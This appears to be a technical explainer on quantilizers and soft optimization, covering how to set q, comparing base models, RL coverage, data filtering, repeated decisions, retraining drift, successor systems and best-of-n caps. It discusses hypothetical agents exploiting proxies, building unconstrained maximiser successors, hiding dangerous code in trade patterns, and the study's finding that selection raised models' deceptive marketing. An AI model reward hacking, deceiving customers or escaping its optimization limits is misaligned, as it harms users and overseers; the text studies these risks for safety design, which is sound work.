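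Underestimating k lowers the floor more than overestimating it does. Designers who believed k was 0.01 when it was really 0.1 would set q at 0.026 and have a floor of −1.5 instead of the 0.90 they could have had. Designers who made the opposite mistake would set q at 0.18 and have a floor of 1.39 instead of 1.94.

Gillen suggests getting the estimate from a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error over new cases of the kind it was trained on. The simplest method is to have people judge the true utility of some base actions not used in training, then add a margin for sampling error. Purely theoretical bounds can be very loose. Gillen cites a bound of about 16% on the error of a digit classifier whose true error was estimated at 1.8%. Overestimating the error does less harm than underestimating it. But a bound based on human judgements covers only the hidden loss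 that the judges can recognize.

Even with the right k, q can be too large or too small for the actual distribution of losses. Suppose all the hidden loss lies in the top thousandth of the base, where each action loses 10 standard deviations, which gives k = 0.01. At q = 0.5, the agent is safe but takes many mediocre actions, and its average true utility is only 0.78. At q = 0.001, only the harmful actions are eligible, and its average true utility is −6.63. For some values of q in between, most eligible actions score well and few are harmful.

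Designers could try to exclude mediocre actions by choosing among all actions that score within, say, 10% of the best available score. This rule makes the second error more likely, because the actions near the top may be the harmful ones. It also removes the cap on how much more often the agent takes an action than the base does. If the actions in that band have a total base probability of one in a million, the agent takes them a million times as often as the base does.

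Trial and error is a poor way to set q, because a quantilizer can fail suddenly, as Demski and Garrabrant warn. Suppose the highest-scoring action is dangerous and has a base probability of 1 in 100,000. A team starts at q = 0.1 and lowers q tenfold after every 50 decisions without an accident. The chance of an accident at each decision is 1 in 10,000 at first, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 100. The team has a 57% chance of completing all 150 decisions safely, while the average proxy score rises from 1.75 to 3.37. At the next setting, the agent takes the dangerous action in one of every ten decisions on average.

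A team in that position has a clean record and a clear reason to lower q again. Gillen concedes that people will be tempted to bypass soft optimization (methods that limit how hard an agent optimizes) because it restricts capabilities. Designers can partly protect against this temptation by setting q in advance from an estimate of k or p and changing it only when that estimate changes.

### Comparing two bases

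A safer base allows stricter selection at the same risk, which can make up for a lower average score. Suppose base A has an average proxy score of 0 and produces a dangerous action once in 10,000 draws. Base B has a lower average but produces one only once in a million draws. Both bases have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. The designers accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent takes a dangerous action.

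Since that chance is at most p/q, the designers can use q = 0.1 with A and q = 0.001 with B. Selection raises A's average proxy score by 1.75 standard deviations and B's by 3.37. B therefore gives the higher average score unless its mean before selection is more than about 1.6 standard deviations below A's.

The tolerable drop in B's mean depends on how much risk the designers accept.

| Accepted chance of a dangerous action | q for A | q for B | Largest drop in mean at which B still matches A |
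|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 1.11 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.61 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.67 |
| 1 in 100,000 | none | 0.1 | any |

The stricter the standard, the more the safer base is worth. In the last row, A is too dangerous even to imitate.

Safer bases may also be narrower, for instance because cautious people avoid experiments that sometimes turn out very well. This matters a great deal under strict selection, because the gain from selection is a multiple of the standard deviation. If B's standard deviation is 0.8, selection at q = 0.001 adds 2.69, and B matches or beats A only if its mean is at most 0.94 below A's. If it is 0.5, selection adds 1.68, and B does worse than A even when their means are equal. Designers comparing two bases should therefore look at the scores of their best outputs as well as their averages.

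B also requires more sampling. An agent needs about 10 candidates to find one in A's top tenth, but about 1,000 to find one in B's top thousandth. Testing B also takes 100 times as many clean samples, about 3 million instead of 30,000. If the designers can draw only ten candidates per decision, they have to run B at q = 0.1 as well. They then give up the full difference in means between A and B, but the limit on the chance of a dangerous action falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

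Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizing brings little advantage for what it requires, and that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. This matches the trade-off between score and cap for a single base, but it leaves out the choice between bases. At the same risk limit, strict selection from B can outperform mild selection from A, even when B is much less capable without selection. The advantage comes from B's low danger rate, so it disappears if designers have overestimated B's safety. If B's true rate were 1 in 100,000, the permitted q would be 0.01, and B would match or outperform A only if its mean score before selection were at most 0.91 below A's.

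### When the safe base lacks the solution

The comparison so far assumes that the safer base produces good actions at some useful rate, but Taylor describes a case in which it doesn't. A person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't solve them the way a person does. The designers train the AI to imitate how the person fills in the grid, and use this imitator as the base. The imitator usually fails to solve the puzzle, so a quantilizer over it usually fails too, unless q is very small.

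Suppose the puzzle has 50 empty cells and the imitator fills each one correctly half the time, independently of the others. It then completes the grid about once in 10^15 attempts. To succeed reliably, the quantilizer would need a q of about 10^-15, which would cap its expected hidden loss at about 10^15 times the base's. The AI can solve the puzzle by its own method, but the quantilizer can't use that method because it isn't in the base.

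A weaker constraint, such as a KL penalty, would let the AI solve the puzzle. But it would also let the AI make some ways of filling the grid far more likely than they are under the base, so nobody could be sure that it was working as a person would. Taylor suggests that a compromise may be needed, such as having people demonstrate a slower method that the AI can follow.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a more general account for language models, arguing that coverage of high-quality responses is necessary and sufficient for later training and best-of-n to succeed. It also finds that cross-entropy, the average loss that developers minimize in pretraining, can predict later performance poorly. Since this average is also a weak test of an imitator's safety, designers choosing between two models need to measure successes and dangerous actions separately.

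*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning with a sparse reward to train models to produce a target quotation. The outcome depended strongly on the models' initial probability of producing the quotation, and models without coverage completely failed to learn. Neither selection nor sparse reward can make use of a success that never appears among the samples.

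### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning can make a model produce exploits often, so designers may prefer to use the model from before this training. How much they give up depends on whether the training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Selecting among the earlier model's outputs can make up for lower reliability, but it can't supply abilities that model lacks.

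Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

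The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all of those its trained version could.

With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 such problems that the base model had answered, 24 had at least one sound solution. Luck is a less likely explanation for the coding results, because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a guess.

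Yue and colleagues also compared the share of problems the trained models solved in one attempt with the share the base model solved within 256 attempts. The base model's share was more than 40 percentage points higher with each of the six training algorithms they used. A quantilizer that selected from the base model's outputs with a perfectly reliable proxy could therefore solve many more problems than the trained models do in one attempt.

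This would require a q of about 1/256 on the hardest of those problems, which caps the rate of dangerous actions at 256 times the base's. The original model would have the better guarantee only if its p were less than 1/256 of the trained model's. Real proxies also give high scores to some wrong answers, and strict selection favours those answers.

The number of extra attempts the base needs varies widely by task. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that one trained model solved 96% of hard graph-colouring problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base. If the base had a 12% chance of solving each problem, it would need about 25 attempts to reach 96%. On a leg-counting task, the trained model led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt, but after 1,024 attempts the base had solved 40% and the trained model 30%. Across six pairs of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained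 models could still solve about 93% to 99% of the problems that their bases could solve.

Which problems a model can no longer solve after training matters as much as how many. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds losses on "boundary" problems, where the base model's samples include the correct answer but it isn't the most common one. Repeated attempts and selection help most on these problems, so a trained model can have a higher average score than its base and still be a worse source of candidates for a quantilizer.

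Later work disputes the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The model also stopped solving some other problems, which can hide the gains in the total. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new.

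*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a larger gap on mazes shown as images. The base model never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, while the trained version solved about 10% of those with two turns. The paper calls this a "hard zero" that no amount of sampling could overcome, but at 95% confidence, 512 failures on a single maze are consistent with a success rate as high as 0.6%, and 256 failures with a rate as high as 1.2%. Zero successes across many mazes is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't show whether a solution is impossible for the base model or just very rare.

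*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of findings. The probability of a solution that needs many correct steps in a row is the product of the steps' probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length. Training on problems that the model can already solve makes each step more reliable, which can bring much longer solutions within reach. In the Sudoku example, raising the chance of filling a cell correctly from 50% to 95% raises the chance of completing the grid from about one in 10^15 to about 8%. The complete solution is therefore new for practical purposes, even though the model could already perform each step.

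On this account, whether the base "already had" the ability makes little difference to a quantilizer, because a success rate of one in 10^15 is as useless as zero. In practice, the base must succeed often enough for designers to use a q whose computing demands and risk they can accept. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that it does for many mathematics and coding problems. It is less likely to do so on longer tasks, because small errors at each step compound.

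Designers can also use another model to add solutions that the base model lacks. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond the model's limit, then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But the new behaviour comes partly from the teacher, so designers would have to trust the teacher as well and estimate k again for the resulting model.

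*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which changing the mix of pretraining data changed which behaviours reinforcement learning later amplified. Designers who want a safer base might therefore begin with the pretraining data.

### What filtering the training data costs

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured what is lost by removing one kind of dangerous knowledge. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final stage. The weaker filter sent flagged documents in the final stage to a small classifier and removed only 4.96% of that stage's data.

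Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, which they tested with questions on general knowledge outside biology, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about potentially dangerous biology when they had to answer without seeing a list of options. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about such biology.

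In the two-base comparison, this is a safer base with almost no drop in mean on unrelated work. The drop could be large on virology or vaccine research, because legitimate researchers need some of the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users' models access to a database of the removed material. Their filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so the database would restore both the ability and the danger. Designers would then have to estimate p for the model with the database attached.

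The benchmark results don't translate directly into a value of p, because they measure what a model knows, while p measures how often an agent does something catastrophic. Knowledge and behavior are closely linked when an action requires rare technical knowledge, but an agent needs no such knowledge to cheat on a test or delete its owner's files. O'Brien and colleagues observe that filtering toxic text has worked less well than filtering scientific text. They speculate that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring precise facts found in few documents, but not general tendencies that don't depend on such facts. If so, filtering would do little to prevent the unauthorized actions seen in recent AI agents.

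The near-zero loss in performance may not hold for larger systems either. The researchers trained their models on 550 billion tokens and did not aim to match the best models of similar size. They caution that removing so much data could affect behaviour in ways that standard benchmarks miss. For a quantilizer, the relevant measure would be the scores of the filtered model's best outputs, since the upper tail could narrow even if the benchmark average stayed the same.

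### Discarding the very top scores

When designers can't make the base safe enough, they might still remove the highest-scoring actions, where extremal Goodhart predicts the largest errors. The standard theorem gives no reason to do this, because it limits the average error without specifying which actions have the largest errors, and removing actions raises that limit.

When scores are smoothly distributed, however, a little trimming barely lowers the average score. A 0.1-quantilizer over a normal base averages 1.75. If it also excludes the top thousandth of the base, its average falls by 0.02 and its highest density ratio rises from 10 to 10.1. With k = 0.01, the floor falls by 0.017, but if all the hidden loss lies in the excluded thousandth, true utility rises by 0.084. Suppose the hidden loss lies either entirely in that thousandth or entirely in the part that remains eligible. Trimming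 then raises expected true utility if the designers put the chance of the first case above about one in six.

Gillen shows that a different kind of knowledge can justify trimming without any such guess. The designers have a model that gives a probability distribution over each action's true utility. They know the model is good on ordinary actions because they have a limit on the average negative log density it assigns to the correct values under γ. They add a constant to keep every term non-negative. Because density ratios are at most 1/q, they can then derive a corresponding limit for the agent's actions, much as in the derivation of the cap. The agent chooses the action probabilities that maximize expected true utility in the worst case this limit allows.

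The results differ because the two limits measure error differently. A limit on average error counts a one-point drop in true utility equally for every action, per unit of base probability. Gillen's limit counts the drop relative to the model's uncertainty about that action. Suppose the model's estimates are normally distributed, with mean 7 and standard deviation 0.5 for share-picking, and mean 20 and standard deviation 20 for the panic. A shortfall of two standard deviations lowers the log density by the same amount for both, but it leaves share-picking worth 6 and the panic worth −20. An agent planning for the worst case therefore has a reason to avoid the panic despite its higher expected score.

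In Gillen's toy examples, the best agent sometimes excluded the top of the ranking where the estimates were too noisy. Gillen agrees that the best agent is always a quantilizer under Taylor's limit on average error.

Gillen's approach requires a model that is uncertain where its predictions are likely to be wrong. This may be easier than predicting true utility, since the model could, for example, become less certain as situations move further from its training data. But top-scoring actions are rare under γ, so a model can be confidently wrong about them and still satisfy the limit on average. Such a model would fail to exclude the harmful actions after a change of regime.

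Trimming also works badly for tasks where success is rare and all-or-nothing. If 1 in 10,000 samples from the base solves a problem and only solutions get the top score, trimming the top 1 in 10,000 removes every solution.

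## Repeated decisions, retraining and successor systems

The 1/q cap applies to one decision. When an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the density ratio of the whole sequence is the product of the ratios at each step, so the agent can end up much further from its base distribution than the cap on a single decision would allow.

In the fund example, traders in the base trade actively on the news with probability 0.049 a day. If the days are independent, the probability of three such days in a row is about 1 in 8,500. A 0.1-quantilizer trades actively on the news with probability 0.49 a day, so its probability of the same run is about 1 in 8.5. Making each choice ten times as likely has made the run of three a thousand times as likely. Suppose one such day is harmless, but three in a row exhaust the fund's credit and force it to sell everything. Designers who multiplied the traders'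 rate of forced sales by 10 would underestimate the agent's rate by a factor of 100. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

### How the factors multiply

Taylor considers an agent that plays two games, naming a number between 0 and 1 in each and receiving that number as its score. The base distribution is uniform. With q at 12.5%, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Such a pair has probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 under the base distribution. If all the hidden loss comes from these pairs, the agent's expected loss is 64 times that of the base distribution.

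The agent could instead rank pairs of numbers by their total and draw from the top 12.5%, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Only an eighth of these pairs have both numbers above 0.875, so the expected loss is 8 times the base's, as the cap requires. The average total is 1.67, compared with 1.88 for separate selection and 1 for the base.

Over T separate selections, the largest possible factor is (1/q)^T, which is ten billion for q = 0.1 and T = 10. An agent reaches this worst case only if all the hidden loss lies in sequences in which every action is from the top tenth. The base produces such a sequence once in ten billion attempts, so designers could not rule out the worst case by testing, since they would need about 30 billion sequences without a loss.

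They could hold the overall factor at 10 by selecting more mildly at each step, with q at about 0.79, or by selecting once over whole sequences. The table compares these options for ten independent decisions with normally distributed scores. Gains are measured in standard deviations of a single decision's score.

| Method | Largest factor on hidden loss | Gain in total proxy score |
|---|---|---|
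| Ten separate selections at q = 0.1 | 10 billion | 17.5 |
| Ten separate selections at q = 0.79 | 10 | 3.6 |
| One selection over whole sequences at q = 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 |

Selecting over whole sequences gains more under the same cap, but the total gain grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, because high and low scores within a sequence partly cancel. Over 1,000 decisions, the agent would average 0.06 standard deviations more per decision than the base distribution. Under a strict lifetime cap, an agent that makes many decisions therefore does little more than imitate the base distribution.

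### When losses add up

Designers can keep the factor at 1/q if they have grounds to believe that hidden loss is additive, meaning that the loss from a series of decisions is the sum of a separate loss for each one. For two independent games with the same base,

expected total loss = 2 × expected loss per game ≤ (2/q) × base's expected loss per game

The right-hand side is 1/q times the base's total loss over both games. The same holds for any number of games.

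The total risk still grows with the number of decisions. Suppose the chance of a dangerous action per decision is 1 in 10,000 for a 0.01-quantilizer and 1 in a million for its base distribution. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one dangerous action is about 63% for the quantilizer and 1% for the base distribution.

The derivation also requires that earlier decisions don't affect which situations come later. Suppose a dangerous situation lies ten steps away, and the base takes each step with probability 1 in 10. The base reaches it once in ten billion attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer whose proxy scores each step highest reaches it every time, even though the loss comes entirely from that situation rather than from the pattern of actions.

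Taylor gives an example in which the harm comes only from the pattern of actions. An agent buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution makes the two equally likely. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the recorded bits as a program. An agent could sell at exactly the minutes that spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Each choice is at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, so if loss were additive across choices, the agent's expected loss would be at most twice the base's. But if the code fixes n of the bits, it appears with probability 2^−n under the base distribution, which is negligible for any program of useful length.

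Taylor points out that independent selection would not lead to this outcome. An agent that ranks each trade by its profit has no reason to write code. But an agent that ranked each trade by its effect on a final score, and expected the program to raise that score, could pick the right bit every minute even at q = 0.5. Taylor thinks independent selection is usually safe and asks, without answering, whether some condition could permit it while forbidding patterns like this one.

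### Selecting a whole policy

Designers can avoid assuming additivity by having the agent select once, over whole policies. A policy specifies what the agent will do in every situation it may meet. The designers rank the base's policies by expected total score, and the agent draws one from the top fraction q. No policy is then more than 1/q times as likely as under the base, so the cap covers any harm, including harm that depends on a pattern of actions. The agent must keep the policy it drew for as long as it operates, because drawing again would be a second selection and would introduce another factor of 1/q.

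The difficulty with quantilizing over whole policies is computational. A million choices between buying and selling allow 2^1,000,000 sequences, and a policy must also specify how to respond to whatever the agent might observe. If q is moderate, designers can avoid listing every policy by sampling a few dozen from the base distribution and keeping a high-scoring one. They still have to predict how each sampled policy would turn out over the agent's whole life, which may take a lot of computation. If q is very small, sampling no longer works and the agent has to search.

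*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) solves the problem for finite Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a fixed number of states and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action. Each state has a known reward, which serves as the proxy, and an unknown penalty, which is the hidden loss. Each step of delay reduces the weight of rewards and penalties by a constant factor.

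In this setting the relevant ratio compares time spent in states. If traders spend one day in 1,000 heavily in debt and the agent spends one day in 50 that way, the ratio for that state is 20 (leaving aside the discount for later days). Let r be the highest such ratio over all states, and k the base's average penalty. The agent's guarantee is then

average reward − k × r

This is the floor from the single-decision case with r in place of 1/q. A quantilal policy is one that maximizes the guarantee.

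Kosoy finds the policy with a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. These shares can't be negative and must add up to one, the time spent in each state must match the rate at which the agent enters it, and states that the base never visits get no time. Dividing an action's share by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action there. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the policy needs no memory.

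The method requires the agent to know the transition probabilities, the current state and the share of time the base spends in each state. It also attaches each penalty to a single state, so it covers the dangerous situation ten steps away but not, as it stands, harm that comes from a pattern rather than a single state. To cover such harm in the share-trading example, each state would have to include the contents of the file. That would make the number of states astronomical, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number would be too slow to use.

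### Training on selected outputs

Developers often train a model's next version on the outputs that score highest on a proxy, which makes the selected distribution the next base. If the new model learns that distribution exactly, selecting its top tenth by the same proxy gives the top hundredth of the original base. Three such rounds at q = 0.1 are equivalent to quantilizing the original base once at q = 0.001.

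In the fund example, those three rounds would raise the probability of the panic from 1 in 1,000 to a certainty. Developers who compared each model only with its predecessor would see only a tenfold increase each time. They can find the total increase by measuring the rate of dangerous actions again in each new model, or by multiplying together the increases from every round since the original base.

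Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) deliberately use the same multiplication in *BOND*. Their method trains a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n would have chosen, then uses the trained model as the starting point for another round. Applying best-of-n M times is equivalent to applying best-of-n^M to the original model, because the winner among group winners is the winner overall. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore amount to best-of-1,024. They use small repeated steps because these take less computation and are more stable, and because it is hard to choose one large n in advance. They warn that too large an n eventually over-optimizes the reward model, so the number of rounds also needs a limit.

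Users can drive the same process without anyone planning it. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for a prompt, users pick a favourite, and the favourites enter datasets for later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that trains on such choices. When users pick one of K outputs, each round multiplies the probability of any output by less than K. With four pictures, ten rounds could increase that probability by a factor of up to about a million.

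If the model trains only on the chosen outputs, it converges on whichever of its original outputs have the highest reward, until its outputs no longer differ in reward. When K is very large, t rounds give the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence results to users whose preferences vary. Both analyses assume that the model can learn the selected distribution.

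Mixing in data from the original base can stop the drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence then stays bounded, and a similar calculation limits the density ratio. Let s be the share of selected outputs in each round's training data, with the rest coming from the original base. If the ratio to the original base is at most r before a round, it is at most (1 − s) + sKr afterwards. When s is below 1/K, this never exceeds

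(1 − s)/(1 − sK)

With K = 4, the lifetime limit is 1.5 if selected outputs make up 10% of the data, and 4 if they make up 20%. At 25% or more, the calculation gives no limit. For training on a quantilizer's outputs, 1/q replaces K, so at q = 0.1 the selected share would have to stay below 10% for there to be a limit.

Developers may also inherit the effects of other people's selection. In an experiment in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), two image models with conflicting preferences were retrained in a shared loop. Increasing the share of curated data for one model made both models' images turn warm-toned sooner, raising that model's reward and lowering the other's. A developer who trains on web data may therefore start from a base distribution that other people's proxies have already shifted.

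### Moving the reference for a KL penalty

A similar drift occurs in reinforcement learning when developers measure the KL penalty against the previous stage's model. The best model under a penalty of strength β weights each output of the reference model by exp(U/β). If that model becomes the new reference, a second stage applies the same weight again, so the total weight is exp(2U/β). After m stages, the result is the same as that of a single stage with a penalty of β/m against the original model.

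Developers have practical reasons for changing the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty for moving away from the reference can grow to dominate training, so that the model hardly changes. Its method therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar method that updates the reference at fixed intervals, which allows steady change but prevents a single large jump.

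Moving the reference doesn't always make a model exploit its proxy more. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments in which resetting the reference did better than both a penalty that was weaker from the start and one that weakened on a schedule with the same theoretical optimum at each stage. The suggested reason is that each new reference keeps the model near a region where the reward model has so far worked well. This is evidence that gradual steps can be safer than a loose penalty, but resets still remove the original limit on how far the model can move from the first model.

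### Selecting for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how one round of selection affects honesty in two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products, using a real product description. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personas, who chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the model for one pass on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

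They then had the trained models write pitches for 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked each pitch against the product description for misrepresentation. Customers chose between the trained model's pitches and the original model's, and the second column below shows how far the trained model's share exceeded 50%.

| Model and training | Excess share of choices | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Factor |
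|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches only | 0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.57 |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% | 1.40 |
| Llama, preferred pitches only | 6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% | 1.06 |
| Llama, with text feedback | 5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% | 1.14 |

The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing in the paper's headline come from different training methods. Llama trained only on preferred pitches gained 6.3 points with a 5.7% rise in deception, while Llama trained with text feedback gained 5.9 points with a 14.0% rise. The gain in approval seems real, since people preferred the text-feedback model's pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

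Choosing one of two pitches can at most double the probability of any pitch, so selection alone could at most double the rate of misrepresentation. All four factors are below two, and they stay below two when the simulated customers have demographic profiles instead of biographies, where the largest rise is 47%. But the counts are small. Qwen went from about 9 misleading pitches to 15 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The standard deviations that El and Zou report come from repeating the check, so they don't capture this source of error.

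Two of Qwen's results for social media posts exceed the limit. Its rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 3.97% after training on preferred posts, a factor of 2.4, and to 4.79% with text feedback, a factor of 2.9. One explanation is that training generalizes, so a model that learns a more dramatic style from the winning posts also invents more details than those posts contained. Text feedback also adds a training signal that the limit doesn't cover. But the original rate represents only 17 posts with disinformation, and a true factor of two is within the sampling error for both results. Llama's disinformation rate fell under both methods. With the demographic audience, Qwen's fell by 12% without text feedback and rose by 77% with it.

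El and Zou ran only one round. Seven rounds of the same selection could multiply the rate of misrepresentation by up to 128, enough in principle to take Qwen's rate from 0.91% to 100%. If training can also raise the rate by more than selection allows, designers can't rely on multiplying the factors and have to test each new model.

### Successor systems

An agent that writes software might build another agent. The limit p/q applies to this too, so MIRI expects a quantilizer to avoid delegating to a maximiser if such delegation is very rare in its base distribution.

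That protection is weaker than it looks over a long life, because it fails if the agent creates even one maximiser, and the cap doesn't limit what that maximiser does. An agent could also assemble a maximiser from parts that are each ordinary, so the danger would come from how the parts are combined. And p may not be small if the base distribution imitates machine-learning engineers, because building powerful optimizers is their job.

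Demski and Garrabrant raise a different objection. They doubt that quantilization will "tile", meaning that a quantilizer would build successors that are also quantilizers. A quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself, because it ranks successors by their expected proxy score, and a successor that selects more strictly will usually score higher.

Suppose that 90% of the successor designs in the base distribution keep q at 0.1, 9% lower it to 0.01 and 1% have no limit, and that looser designs score higher. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top tenth, so it has a 90% chance of building a 0.01-quantilizer and a 10% chance of building an agent with no limit. A 0.01-quantilizer choosing its own successor from the same base draws from the top 1%, which contains only designs with no limit. The limit therefore disappears within two generations, even though 99%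 of the designs in the base have one.

A successor that keeps the same q may still have a different base distribution. If it imitates its predecessor's selected behaviour instead of the original people's behaviour, the 1/q factors multiply, as they do in retraining.

Some proofs show that an agent can trust a more capable successor, but Demski and Garrabrant note that they cover only limited designs, such as satisficers aiming for a threshold. Until someone extends these proofs to quantilizers, designers can restrict the base distribution so that it gives zero probability to changing the agent's own code or training another system. A learned imitator rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so designers who use one as the base would have to block those actions outside the model and decide on each upgrade themselves.

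## Approximating a quantilizer with real models

Designers can approximate a quantilizer with any model they can sample from and any proxy they can compute, without listing the possible answers or knowing their probabilities. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a calibration batch of answers from the model, using the same prompt and sampling settings that the agent will use.
2. Score each answer with the proxy.
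3. Set the cut-off at the score that a fraction q of the batch reaches.
4. Draw new answers one at a time and reject any that score below the cut-off.
5. Return the first answer that passes, which is a random draw from the model's passing answers.

Each new answer passes with probability q, so the agent needs 1/q draws on average, or 100 at q = 0.01. About one time in 100, it would need more than 458. Designers can limit the number of draws and, if nothing passes, return one further draw without selection, which carries only the base distribution's own risk. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the same limit and fallback in a related method.

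Each prompt needs its own cut-off score. Suppose a score of 8 marks the top 1% of answers to an ordinary request, but only one answer in a million to a harder request reaches it. An agent that used 8 as the cut-off for both would keep sampling on the harder request until it found such an answer, making it a quantilizer with a q of one in a million on that request.

### Error in the cut-off

A calibration batch gives only an estimate of the cut-off. Suppose designers draw 1,000 answers and use the tenth-highest score, aiming for q = 0.01. About one time in 20, fewer than 0.54% of the model's answers will reach that score, and the cap will be above 184 times the base's hidden loss instead of 100 times. With 10,000 answers and the hundredth-highest score, the cap will be above about 119 times the base's hidden loss equally often.

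They can remove this error from the cap by drawing a fresh batch of N answers for every decision and returning one of the k highest-scoring at random. The agent can return an answer a only if a is in the batch, and it returns each copy with probability at most 1/k. The batch contains Nγ(a) copies on average, so

chance of returning a ≤ Nγ(a)/k

When k/N = q, this equals the quantilizer's limit. The estimation error now slightly lowers the proxy score. For normally distributed scores, choosing from the top 10 of 100 gives an average of 1.73 standard deviations above the base's mean, compared with 1.75 for an exact 0.1-quantilizer. Each answer requires N draws instead of 1/q.

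### Best-of-n has the same cap

At k = 1, the batch method becomes best-of-n, which is already widely used. By the inequality, best-of-n returns each answer with at most n times its base probability. Its expected hidden loss is therefore at most n times the base's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

Best-of-n scores a little lower than the quantilizer under that cap, averaging 1.54 standard deviations against 1.75 at n = 10, and 2.51 against 2.67 at n = 100. Best-of-n makes an answer that beats a fraction u of the base n × u^(n−1) times as likely, which reaches n only at the very top. With n = 100, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as likely, and about 37% of the agent's answers come from below the top 1%, so designers who inspected only the top 1% of the base would not see answers like these.

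The proof requires each draw to follow the base distribution. It doesn't apply if designers ask the model for 100 different plans in one reply, because the hundredth plan may be much stranger than a plan the model would write first.

The proof does not use the scores, so the cap holds for any way of choosing among the n answers. A cap also holds when the number of draws varies, if the draws are independent and the agent decides when to stop without knowing what comes next. The cap is then the average number of draws. For example, a person who regenerates an answer until one looks good, and takes 30 attempts on average, can make no answer more than 30 times as likely.

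*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) analyses two variants. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely, so its cap is also n. Best-of-Poisson adds one to a random number with mean μ, draws that many answers and keeps the best, so its cap is μ + 1.

They also present a theorem about how average true utility changes with n, but it can't be right as worded. Under the theorem, the average for any bounded, non-negative true utility either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point, which would make the best n easy to find. Suppose, however, that answers between the 50th and 80th percentiles by proxy score and those in the top 1% are worth 1, and all others are worth nothing. Average true utility under best-of-n is then 0.31 at n = 1, 0.42 at n = 3, 0.18 at n = 15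 and 0.63 at n = 100, so it turns twice. Designers who search for the best n therefore can't assume that true utility won't rise again after the first peak.

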